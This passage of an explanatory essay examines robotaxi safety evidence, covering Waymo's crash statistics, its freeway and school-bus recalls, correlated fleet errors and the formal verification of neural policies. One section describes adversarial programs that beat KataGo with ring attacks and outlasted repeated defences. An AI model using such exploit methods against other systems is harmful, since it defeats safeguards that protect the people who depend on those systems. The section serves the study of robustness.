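RAND, an American research institute, made this calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives about 275 million miles. The 2025 rate of 1.10 gives 273 million. The distance grows as human driving improves. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which raises the distance to 303 million.

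Waymo's 271.3 million miles fell just short of the 2025 figure. In June, CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quoted the company as saying it drove more than four million miles a week, so its total was probably around 360 million by early December. That would be enough at any of these rates if nobody had died, but Zipper reports that Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles.

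In one of those crashes, a human driver doing 98 mph ran into a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of them bumped an empty Waymo, as Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, recounts. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. But the human statistics also include deaths that the other driver caused, so a fair count cannot drop such crashes from one side only. With each death the required distance grows:

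| Deaths so far | Miles needed at 1.10 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Even a much safer fleet will often fail the strictest version of this test, which allows no deaths in 273 million miles. A fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 22% chance of passing.

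The same uncertainty undermines the claim that Waymos have a higher death rate than human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher whom Zipper interviewed, reached that conclusion by dividing Waymo's 127 million miles by two fatal crashes and comparing the result with the roughly 80 million miles that American drivers cover per death. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 525 million. He also compared different units, fatal crashes involving a Waymo and deaths across all vehicles.

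The national rate is a poor benchmark for Waymo because it covers rural highways and drunk drivers on freeways at night. Waymo advises against using national averages for this reason and says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion from deaths alone. If the death rate on its streets were half the national one, every distance in the table would double. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about two billion miles.

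Claims about injuries are much better supported than claims about deaths because injuries are more common. Human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had about 182. Allowing for chance, the reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%. For serious injuries, Waymo had three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and the reduction is between 85% and 99%. For deaths, the expected number is only about three, so one crash more or less would change the estimate considerably. These ranges account only for chance, and a faulty benchmark could still shift them.

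The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to Zipper that the injury evidence is already strong enough to show this. The evidence is strong enough for injuries on city streets, and it makes fewer deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. The inference from injuries to deaths would fail if the software had a rare fault that killed people without adding many injuries, or if, as Liu suggests, taxi passengers wear seat belts less often.

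### New software, old miles

All these totals pool years of driving by successive versions of the software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a good record with an earlier version cannot rule out a serious fault in the new one. After Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a flawed update might have caused this. Waymo replied that every major update goes through testing and review.

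Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles that the count of injury crashes can restart with each new software version. At four million miles a week, it drives about 17 million miles a month, over which human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes and Waymo, at its present rate, about 12. A month is therefore enough to show that a new version still does better than human drivers. It is also about enough to notice that an update has doubled the injury rate, since 23 crashes instead of 12 would be unlikely to happen by chance. A week is too short to detect a doubling, because the difference would be only five crashes instead of three.

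If the evidence on deaths had to start from zero with every software version, no version would stay on the road long enough to pass. A monthly total can also hide a fault that appears only in one rare situation. A regulator could impose the modest requirement that injury crashes be published by software version, which would show whether the pooled average still describes the cars on the road. Waymo currently pools versions because smaller samples make its statistics weaker.

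### Which human driver?

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This is the right comparison if each robotaxi trip replaces an average human-driven trip. But a state could also reduce crashes by enforcing drink-driving laws or requiring better safety equipment, and a passenger may be choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional. The legal standard may also be higher than average driving, such as that of a competent and careful driver.

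Nobody can directly calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. To match Waymo, they would need an injury-crash rate per mile 5.6 times lower than the average driver's. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs.

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo directly with newer cars, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than people in recent cars with modern driver assistance. These figures imply that recent cars had about 20% fewer such claims than the average, which accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Automatic emergency braking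 halves rear-end crashes, which are only about a quarter of all crashes.

Comparing robotaxis with professional drivers is harder. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, written with Hunter College, argues that cities should compare robotaxis with licensed for-hire drivers, who are safer than the general public. According to Gothamist, the report found that Waymo's national rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire fleet. But Waymo's figure comes from other cities, and the researchers warn of discrepancies in New York's data. Miller adds that the 98 mph crash in San Francisco accounts for a third of the case against Waymo. For-hire drivers are a sound benchmark, but about three crashes are too few to show that Waymo is less safe than they are.

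All these rates are per mile, but the third premise concerns total harm. Zipper points out that pleasant, convenient robotaxis may lead people to travel more by car. At 18% of the human injury rate, Waymo would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injuries rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a subway ride takes no human driver off the road, so any risk it brings is additional.

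### Deploying a slightly better system early

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is large, but newer companies may ask to deploy systems that are only slightly safer than people. For such cases, Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing a marginally safer system now could prevent more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

Suppose automated cars replaced 100 billion miles of human driving a year, in which 1,100 people now die. A system 10% safer than human drivers would save 110 lives a year. If a system that is 80% safer will arrive in ten years either way, deploying the first system now would save 1,100 lives over those ten years without changing the number of deaths afterward.

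The argument depends on the words "either way". The better system will save 880 lives a year once it arrives, so if early crashes turn the public against automated cars and delay it by more than 15 months, the early start will lead to more deaths than it prevents. Such a reaction is plausible, because there is evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers (Tech Brew, 2026). In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. General Motors closed the company 14 months later. Regulators had also found that Cruise was not fully truthful about the crash, so the case shows the effects of concealment as well as of the crash itself.

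Koopman expects society to judge robotaxis incident by incident, whatever the overall statistics. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association argues in Smart Cities Dive that judgements should rest on millions of miles of data rather than one viral video. Koopman may well be right about how people will react. If so, the calculation should include the loss of public trust, but that loss does not make a system with fewer victims more dangerous.

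A better average can also hide a shift of risk from some people to others. For example, a system could prevent many crashes at intersections but hit more people at dusk. Jang cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding in which automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human-driven ones in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times more at dawn and dusk. Their data mixed driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so the figure does not describe Waymo. It is still a reason for regulators to ask for results by time of day and type of road user before accepting a small average gain.

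A small safety gain is also hard to prove. To show with 95% confidence that a system is 10% safer, a fleet must cover a distance in which human drivers would have roughly 240 injury crashes or deaths, depending on which is being measured. That distance is about 65 million miles for injury crashes, at Waymo's benchmark rate, and about 22 billion miles for deaths. A company could therefore deploy a slightly safer system based on injury data, but its claim to save lives would remain a guess for years. RAND's reasoning is much stronger for a system with Waymo's measured advantage, where waiting would have meant hundreds more injury crashes.

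### How much of this is the learned policy?

The second premise is about a system, and Waymo's system includes much more than a policy trained by trial and error. IIHS's 2020 analysis, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that perceiving better and never being drunk or tired would prevent only about a third of crashes. Preventing the rest would depend on the car's driving decisions. Waymo's 82% therefore suggests that cautious driving plays a large part. Some of that caution may come from simple rules that an engineer can write in a line of code, such as keeping to the speed limit.

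The sensors also contribute. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, quotes the view that Waymo's lidar allows a level of safety that Tesla's cameras cannot. Comparing the two companies cannot establish this, because they also differ in maps, software, operating domains and years of experience.

Waymo's remote staff can advise a car that is unsure what to do. They are too slow to help in a split second, but they may keep the car out of situations that require such fast reactions. Cummings argues that a safety claim is incomplete unless it accounts for this help. An outside audit found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice, but the company does not publish how often this assistance changes what a car does.

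The onboard validation layer could matter most. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. If the layer prevented 3.1 of these crashes per million miles, or one every 320,000 miles, the policy on its own would be no safer than the average driver. Waymo does not say how often the layer steps in, so its record could reflect an excellent policy that rarely needs correction or a mediocre one that the layer often corrects. The record supports letting the whole system drive on city streets, but it is not direct evidence for letting a learned policy control the brakes without that layer.

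Tesla's figures provide even less evidence about reinforcement learning. The company says its network imitates good human drivers, and it attributes part of the result to driver monitoring and human takeovers. The closest public evidence is still the 2022 experiment by researchers at Waymo and Google, in which trial-and-error learning helped only in the hardest simulated clips. Waymo could help answer the question by simulating the moments when the validation layer intervened, with the layer removed, and publishing how many end in a crash.

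## Unpredictable behaviour outside the training conditions

Waymo's injury rate on city streets is a good guide to next month's rate if the streets, the software and the people nearby stay roughly the same. People who call learned policies unpredictable often fear what happens when one of these changes. But they use "unpredictable" in at least four senses, and not every kind of unpredictability is a reason to keep a policy off the road.

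### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

Many policies trained by reinforcement learning calculate a probability for each possible action, then select one at random according to those probabilities. Exploration during training depends on this randomness, but once a policy is frozen, an engineer can remove it by always taking the most probable action, so the same input always gives the same output. The randomness matters little morally. If a policy brakes too late once in a billion encounters, the risk to pedestrians is the same whether or not chance determines which encounter it is.

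Even a deterministic policy can be too complex for anyone to foresee its next action. Nobody can read six million parameters and tell how far a car will swerve. But people can often predict a result without predicting each step. An amateur playing a leading Go program can't guess its next move but can be fairly sure of losing. Complexity matters mainly to people near the car, who have to predict its movements to keep out of its way.

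Under distribution shift, a policy meets situations that differ from those in its training, and its behaviour may get worse. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, describe precisely how this can end in a crash. They define the feasible set of a policy π as all the starting states from which π keeps the car safe at every later step:

F = {s₀ : sₜ is safe for t = 0, 1, 2, …, when the action is always π(sₜ)}

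In some states, a car is still undamaged but will eventually crash if the policy stays in control. Another driver running a red light can put a car in such a state. From some of these states, a different policy could still steer the car back to one the original policy can handle. Guan and Li added corrections for only those recoverable states and cut safety incidents by 48% in simulations of urban driving. This suggests that a better action was still available in about half of the incidents.

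Finally, an adversary may search for the inputs that a policy handles worst. The adversary can then trigger at will an error that ordinary traffic would trigger once in a century.

Distribution shift and adversarial failures matter most morally, because in both cases the evidence used to approve the cars no longer predicts how they will behave. A regulator who accepts a small, measured risk on the public's behalf has not agreed to the unmeasured risk that these failures create.

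### The curse of rarity

Companies would like to train their policies on dangerous situations before the cars meet them, but such situations provide few examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why this makes learning so slow. In training, a program repeatedly estimates the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. It does so by averaging the adjustments X that n samples of driving suggest:

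μ₁ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

Suppose that only a fraction ρ of the samples are critical moments, such as crashes and near misses, and that the adjustments from all other samples average out to zero. Those ordinary samples then carry no information about safety, but they still add noise. Liu and Feng compare μ₁ with a second estimate, μ₂, which counts every ordinary sample as exactly zero. Both estimates are correct on average. If ordinary moments are as noisy as critical ones, the variances differ by at least a factor of 1/ρ:

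Var(μ₁) ≥ Var(μ₂) / ρ

If one moment in a million is critical, the usual method needs at least a million times as much driving to be equally precise. The assumption about noise is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random.

The obvious remedy is to train on critical moments, as Lu and colleagues did when they selected the hardest tenth of their clips, but someone has to identify those moments first. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because training must also include near misses in which the car responded correctly. And a company can select only from situations it has recorded or imagined.

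Simulated practice fills the gaps in an agent's training only if the simulator's designers know how people behave in rare events. If one pedestrian in a million steps out without looking and the simulator sets that probability at zero, the figure is off by only a millionth, but the agent gets no training in how to respond.

Testing on real roads is slow for the same reason. Suppose a police officer waves a car to a stop and then disappears behind a lorry once in every ten million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week would take almost six months to encounter ten such cases. Liu and Feng's point about rare situations has held up better than their judgement that automated cars were far less safe than people. They wrote before large driverless fleets existed, and that judgement no longer holds for Waymo on city streets.

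### Waymo on the freeway in 2026

Waymo's cars began using freeways in three regions in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first known problems with roadworks came five months later. Waymo's June recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six incidents in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures.

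On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone that month, said there were signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that police chased the car. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

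In the filing, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It does not say which cause applied to which car. A failure to recognise the zone calls for better perception. Wrong priorities would be more worrying, because the car would have detected the zone and made a bad trade-off by driving through it anyway.

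The June recall covered all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a human. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more scope to help. Driverless freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and every car had the update by 29 June. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reports that riders returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix. The Bay Area was to follow within days, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

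The improvement did not last. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the November filings, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

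On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding "an imminent hazard to public safety" for people working in construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". None of the autumn's closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury.

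Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes and had no software remedy yet, so the cars stayed off freeways. The other concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision. On 8 May, AutoSpies recounts, a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The officer's instruction was still part of the state of the world but no longer in the car's current observation. Waymo completed the software update for this second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

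There was another recall in May because, on faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The stated causes do not show that reinforcement learning was at fault. Waymo describes failures to recognise, predict or prioritise something, but does not say how it trained the components responsible. Wrong priorities could come from a reward function that gave too little weight to road closures, from imitation learning, or from a value that an engineer set by hand. The incidents do not clearly show distribution shift either. Freeways were fairly new to the driverless service, but roadworks are routine, and Waymo may have trained its software on thousands of them.

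### School buses before and after the remedy

The school-bus case involves a change in the software rather than in the world outside. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo explains in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), that its cars had long had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The feature did no known harm around stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove past it because the software classified them as blocking it.

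This can be seen as distribution shift inside the car. The feature for making way stayed the same, but it began to receive predictions unlike earlier ones. Testing each part separately can miss such a fault, because each may work properly on its own.

The first known case came on 22 September, and Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By early December, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one in which a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet quotes the district as saying that five of the violations followed a reassuring letter from Waymo dated 5 November. Those five do not prove that the correction failed, because some cars did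 not receive it until 17 November.

A violation on 12 January 2026 did involve a car with the new software. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

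In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. The remedy may therefore have removed the fault Waymo designed it to fix but left other causes of the same violation, including human error.

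### The same mistake in every car

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup's front end stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo predicted the pickup's movement wrongly and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo made the same wrong prediction and hit the same pickup, as CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports. Two human drivers could also have made this mistake, but they would have made it independently, whereas cars that run identical software misjudge the same situations.

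When cars share the same errors, the harm can be concentrated in fewer incidents even if the average error rate is unchanged. Suppose 100 cars pass each road closure and each car wrongly enters 1% of the time. The table compares drivers who err independently with cars that all react to a given closure in the same way.

| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cars entering, per closure | 1 | 1 |
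| Closures that no car enters | 37% | 99% |
| Closures that ten or more cars enter | fewer than 1 in 10 million | 1% |

Real traffic falls between the two columns. Waymos reach a closure in different lanes and among different vehicles, so they may not all make the same mistake, and human drivers sometimes copy one another's mistakes, as some may have done at the bus in Austin. But a road crew has more reason to fear the next car after a Waymo drives through the cones than after a distracted person does.

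Correlated errors also weaken the statistical evidence. The earlier calculation of the miles needed to support a claim about deaths assumed that deaths occur independently. If the errors of any two cars at a site have a correlation of r, n cars there provide only as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cars. With r = 0.5, seven cars at one closure count as fewer than two. A long record in ordinary traffic can therefore provide little information about an unusual situation that would affect the whole fleet at once.

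Some failures that affect many vehicles at once do not appear in crash rates. CBS News mentions that Waymos shut down during a power outage in San Francisco and disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Large numbers of human drivers would be unlikely to stop in the road for the same reason.

However, identical software has the great advantage that one correction reaches every car. When a person hits an oddly towed pickup, other drivers don't learn to avoid the next one. Waymo updated its whole fleet within weeks of the Phoenix collisions. After the first known school-bus violation, it took eight weeks to finish installing the correction, and no campaign could retrain 3,067 human drivers that fast.

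How much this advantage is worth depends on whether the corrections work. Eleven more closed-lane incidents occurred in the autumn despite the freeway update in June. These may have involved different closures from those in the spring, in which case the update fixed particular examples without teaching the software to recognise closed lanes in general. Updates can also cause harm, and one of them introduced the school-bus fault. Guan and Li note that retraining a driving policy on one group of situations may change its output in others, and that the usual precautions do not eliminate this risk.

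Taking cars off certain roads has been a more dependable fleet-wide measure than correcting their software. Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incidents in May, without first having to understand the fault. It was slower in the autumn, when closed-lane incidents accumulated from 1 October but the company suspended freeway rides only on the day California acted. Fast correction should count in favour of identical software only if companies have to stop a manoeuvre after a few similar errors and may resume it only when new tests include variations on the original failure.

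### What Go programs reveal about rare errors

Researchers have studied the cycle of failure, correction and new failure more closely in the board game Go, where players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available program that trains by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a second program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring.

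The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of the Go program KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Ordinary games were unlikely to reveal the weakness, because sensible opponents do not play this way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

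- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary. After further training, which took 8% as much computing as the defence, that adversary won 92% of its games.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to resist it. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, then won 81% of its games.
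- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. It also lost to ring attacks.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. They look similar to people, and a novice can learn to defend against them, but KataGo did not generalise from one to another. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore strange positions. This gives some support to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' decision to include varied drivers in their traffic simulator, though it does not show that the drivers were varied enough.

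The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched longer before each move, but an adversary still won 56% of its games against the strongest version from May 2024 when that version used 65,536 search steps per move. A driving policy that must act within a tenth of a second can't gain much protection from longer search.

The comparison with traffic is limited because the adversaries could query KataGo as often as they liked, while outsiders have no such access to a Waymo, and because most road users are trying to avoid a collision. But the experiments show that a system can perform excellently on average and still be incompetent in some situations. They also show that a person can exploit a known weakness without a computer. On the road, the same trick might work on every car in a fleet.

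### "What we cannot predict we may not deploy"

A general argument against learned policies starts from failures like these:

1. Nobody can predict what a learned policy will do in every situation it may meet.
2. Nobody may expose others to deadly danger from something whose behaviour cannot be predicted.
3. Therefore nobody may deploy a learned policy in traffic.

The first premise is true if "predict" means foreseeing each action. But in that sense, the second premise would also bar people from driving. A state licenses 17-year-olds after a short test, without knowing what each of them will do when a tyre bursts. This is reasonable because the state knows roughly how often young drivers crash and considers the rate tolerable.

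If "predict" means estimating how often harm will occur, the second premise is much more plausible. The first premise is then false for Waymo on city streets, where its rate of injury crashes is known fairly precisely. It is still true for freeways, untested new versions of the software, and roads where someone is deliberately trying to cause a failure. The argument then limits where and when a company may deploy a learned policy, but does not rule out deploying one altogether.

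Defenders of the argument can reply that people tolerate human drivers partly because they understand one another's mistakes, not only because the error rates are known. They keep their distance from a weaving car, expect a driver facing a low sun to miss a signal, and look for eye contact before they cross. A machine may give no such warning. At the intersection where the officer was directing traffic, anyone who saw the Waymo stop would have expected it to remain stopped. If people can't anticipate a machine's errors, they can't compensate for them, and each error becomes more dangerous.

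Self-driving cars could plausibly confuse other drivers, but where good crash statistics exist, they already reflect this, because they count the collisions that remain after everyone has tried to avoid them. Waymo's low crash rate on city streets includes any collisions caused by such confusion. Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars, so following drivers seem to anticipate them well enough. People may even find it easier to learn how a uniform fleet behaves than to predict individual human drivers, though a software update could change the fleet's behaviour overnight.

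The reply is stronger where there are no good crash statistics. Eleven closed-lane incidents without a collision could mean that the cars were still avoiding people and machinery, or that the workers were lucky or quick. The crews could not know what the cars would do next and had not agreed to be exposed to that uncertainty.

By November, though, the problem on the freeways was foreseeable. Waymo and its regulators had known since the spring that its cars sometimes entered closed lanes, and they could expect this to happen again if the update was inadequate. California could act on that knowledge without relying on the general argument about unpredictability. It barred the cars from freeways, where the failures had recurred, and let them continue on city streets.

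## What can be verified before deployment

Waymo says it tests every major software update, yet its cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the June update. Testing shows how a policy behaves only in the cases someone has tried. Statistical estimation and formal verification go further. Statistical estimation uses a random sample of cases to infer how often the policy fails. Formal verification proves mathematically that the policy has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

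| Method | Cases examined | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Those someone chose | The policy passed or failed these cases |
| Statistical estimation | A random sample | The failure rate is probably below some limit, if later use resembles the sample |
| Formal verification | Every case in a stated range | The property holds throughout the range, if the mathematical model is right |

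If a policy passes n random, independent cases without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 3,000 passes support a claimed rate below one in 1,000, but no number of passes can show that the rate is zero.

Bragg and Habli (2018) argued in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* that nobody can be sure before deployment that a reinforcement-learning system will decide safely. They had in mind systems that continue to learn. A frozen policy is easier to analyse because it is a fixed mathematical function.

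### Proving something about one decision

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the verification of a single decision using a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs. The policy breaks the rule if and only if

there is an x in X such that f(x) is in Y.

In one example, a robot can go forward, left or right and has an obstacle straight ahead. The set X contains every sensor reading within a noise margin of that scene, and the set Y contains every output that makes the robot go forward. A verifier must either find a reading in X that sends the robot into the obstacle or prove that none exists.

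Some verifiers search a set of possible readings, X, for one that makes the network produce an output in Y, the set of forbidden outputs. Others calculate a set R(X) that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce from X. If R(X) and Y do not overlap, the policy obeys the rule. If R(X) lies inside Y, the policy breaks it. A partial overlap is inconclusive, because R(X) usually includes outputs the network cannot produce from X.

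A toy network shows how this works. Let g be the gap to the car ahead in metres and v the speed in metres per second, so that 2v is the distance covered in two seconds. The network has two neurons, the small units that make up a neural network:

h₁ = max(0, g − 2v)

h₂ = max(0, 2v − g)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose y is the size of the speed correction the network outputs, and the rule forbids corrections above 4. The gap is between 9 and 11, and the speed is between 4 and 6.

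The simplest proof method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity. Since 2v lies between 8 and 12, g − 2v lies between −3 and 3. Each neuron's output is then between 0 and 3, which proves only that y is at most 6, not that it stays within the limit of 4. The bound is too loose because it adds two maxima that cannot occur together. The output h₁ reaches 3 only at a gap of 11 and a speed of 4, and h₂ only at a gap of 9 and a speed of 6.

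Splitting the problem on the sign of g − 2v solves this:

- If g − 2v is zero or positive, h₂ is 0 and y = g − 2v, which is at most 3.
- If g − 2v is negative, h₁ is 0 and y = 2v − g, which is also at most 3.

Every possible input belongs to one of these cases, so the correction never exceeds 3, and the network obeys the rule.

### Why larger networks are hard to verify

Many networks use the function max(0, x), known as ReLU, in their neurons. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks (2018)* explains that the rest of such a network is linear arithmetic, which computers handle easily. Each ReLU can be on or off, and if n of them switch independently, there are 2ⁿ combinations to check. Ten neurons give 1,024 combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

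Verifiers can often avoid most of these splits. If the gap in the example were between 13 and 15 metres, g − 2v would always be positive and there would be nothing to split. Better bounds can also remove the need to split. If x stands for g − 2v and lies between −3 and 3, then max(0, x) is at most (x + 3)/2, and max(0, −x) is at most (3 − x)/2. These two bounds add up to 3, which proves the limit without splitting. The strongest current verifiers combine straight-line bounds like these with splitting where the bounds are too loose.

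No known method can quickly verify every neural network, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test networks built from puzzles in which up to 100 true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions. The network can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify every such network could also quickly solve every such puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that. Computer scientists call a problem at least this difficult NP-hard.

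NP-hardness describes the worst case, and three tools solved all 100 puzzles in the competition. Another tool, SobolBox, samples inputs and does not prove its positive answers, and the organisers rejected 33 of its answers to the same puzzles.

### From collision-avoidance networks to larger ones

The standard test for verifiers uses a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible turn instructions. The verifier in *Reluplex (2017)* could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its main idea, as *Conv-Reluplex (2026)* describes it, is to let a neuron's input and output disagree temporarily, repair the disagreements one at a time, and split a neuron only where necessary.

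The 186 standard questions about these networks originally took between seconds and days to answer, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample shows that a network breaks a rule as written, not necessarily that two aircraft would collide. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is now a worked example of this verification in commercial engineering software.

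Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the competition's overall winner settled 129 of 200 questions, each about slight changes to a single picture. Kaulen and colleagues also report counterexamples that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A proof should therefore leave some margin, such as the gap between the toy network's maximum of 3 and its limit of 4.

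Verifiers can also map the inputs for which a policy fails, which shows engineers where it needs more training. For one small collision-avoidance network, Marzari and colleagues report that computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 91% of the failing region in 13 seconds without including any safe inputs.

### Proving something about a whole trajectory

A policy can choose an acceptable action at every step and still cause a crash, because small errors add up. Verifying a trajectory therefore requires a model F of how the world responds to each action:

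sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, π(sₜ))

Here s and π stand for the state and the policy, as before. The policy is safe from a set X₀ of starting states if all of them lie in its feasible set, that is, if

for every s₀ in X₀ and every t ≥ 0, sₜ is not an unsafe state.

Verifying a trajectory is at least as hard as verifying one decision, since even a one-step trajectory contains a decision. It is usually much harder because the uncertainty after one step becomes the input to the next. If each step overstated the range of possible states by 10%, the range after 50 steps would be about 117 times too wide. The verifier can split the range into smaller pieces to reduce this error, but the number of pieces may multiply at every step. Rules about the order of events, such as staying behind a school bus until its stop arm folds away, add more states to track.

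Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested what four tools can prove about whole trajectories. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons. In the driving test, a car travelling at about 30 metres per second follows another that starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down. Each tool took at most about three seconds to prove that the car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, although one tool assumed that the network acts continuously rather than ten times a second. The proofs cover two cars on a straight line, with known equations of motion and no sensor errors.

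A controller trained by reinforcement learning to dock a spacecraft must keep below a speed limit that falls as it approaches another spacecraft. It does so in simulation, but no tool has been able to prove that it will do so for 40 seconds from the full range of starting states. One tool succeeded after researchers halved the range of starting velocities. The docking network has roughly 68,000 parameters, compared with about three million for the policy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained by self-play to drive in traffic.

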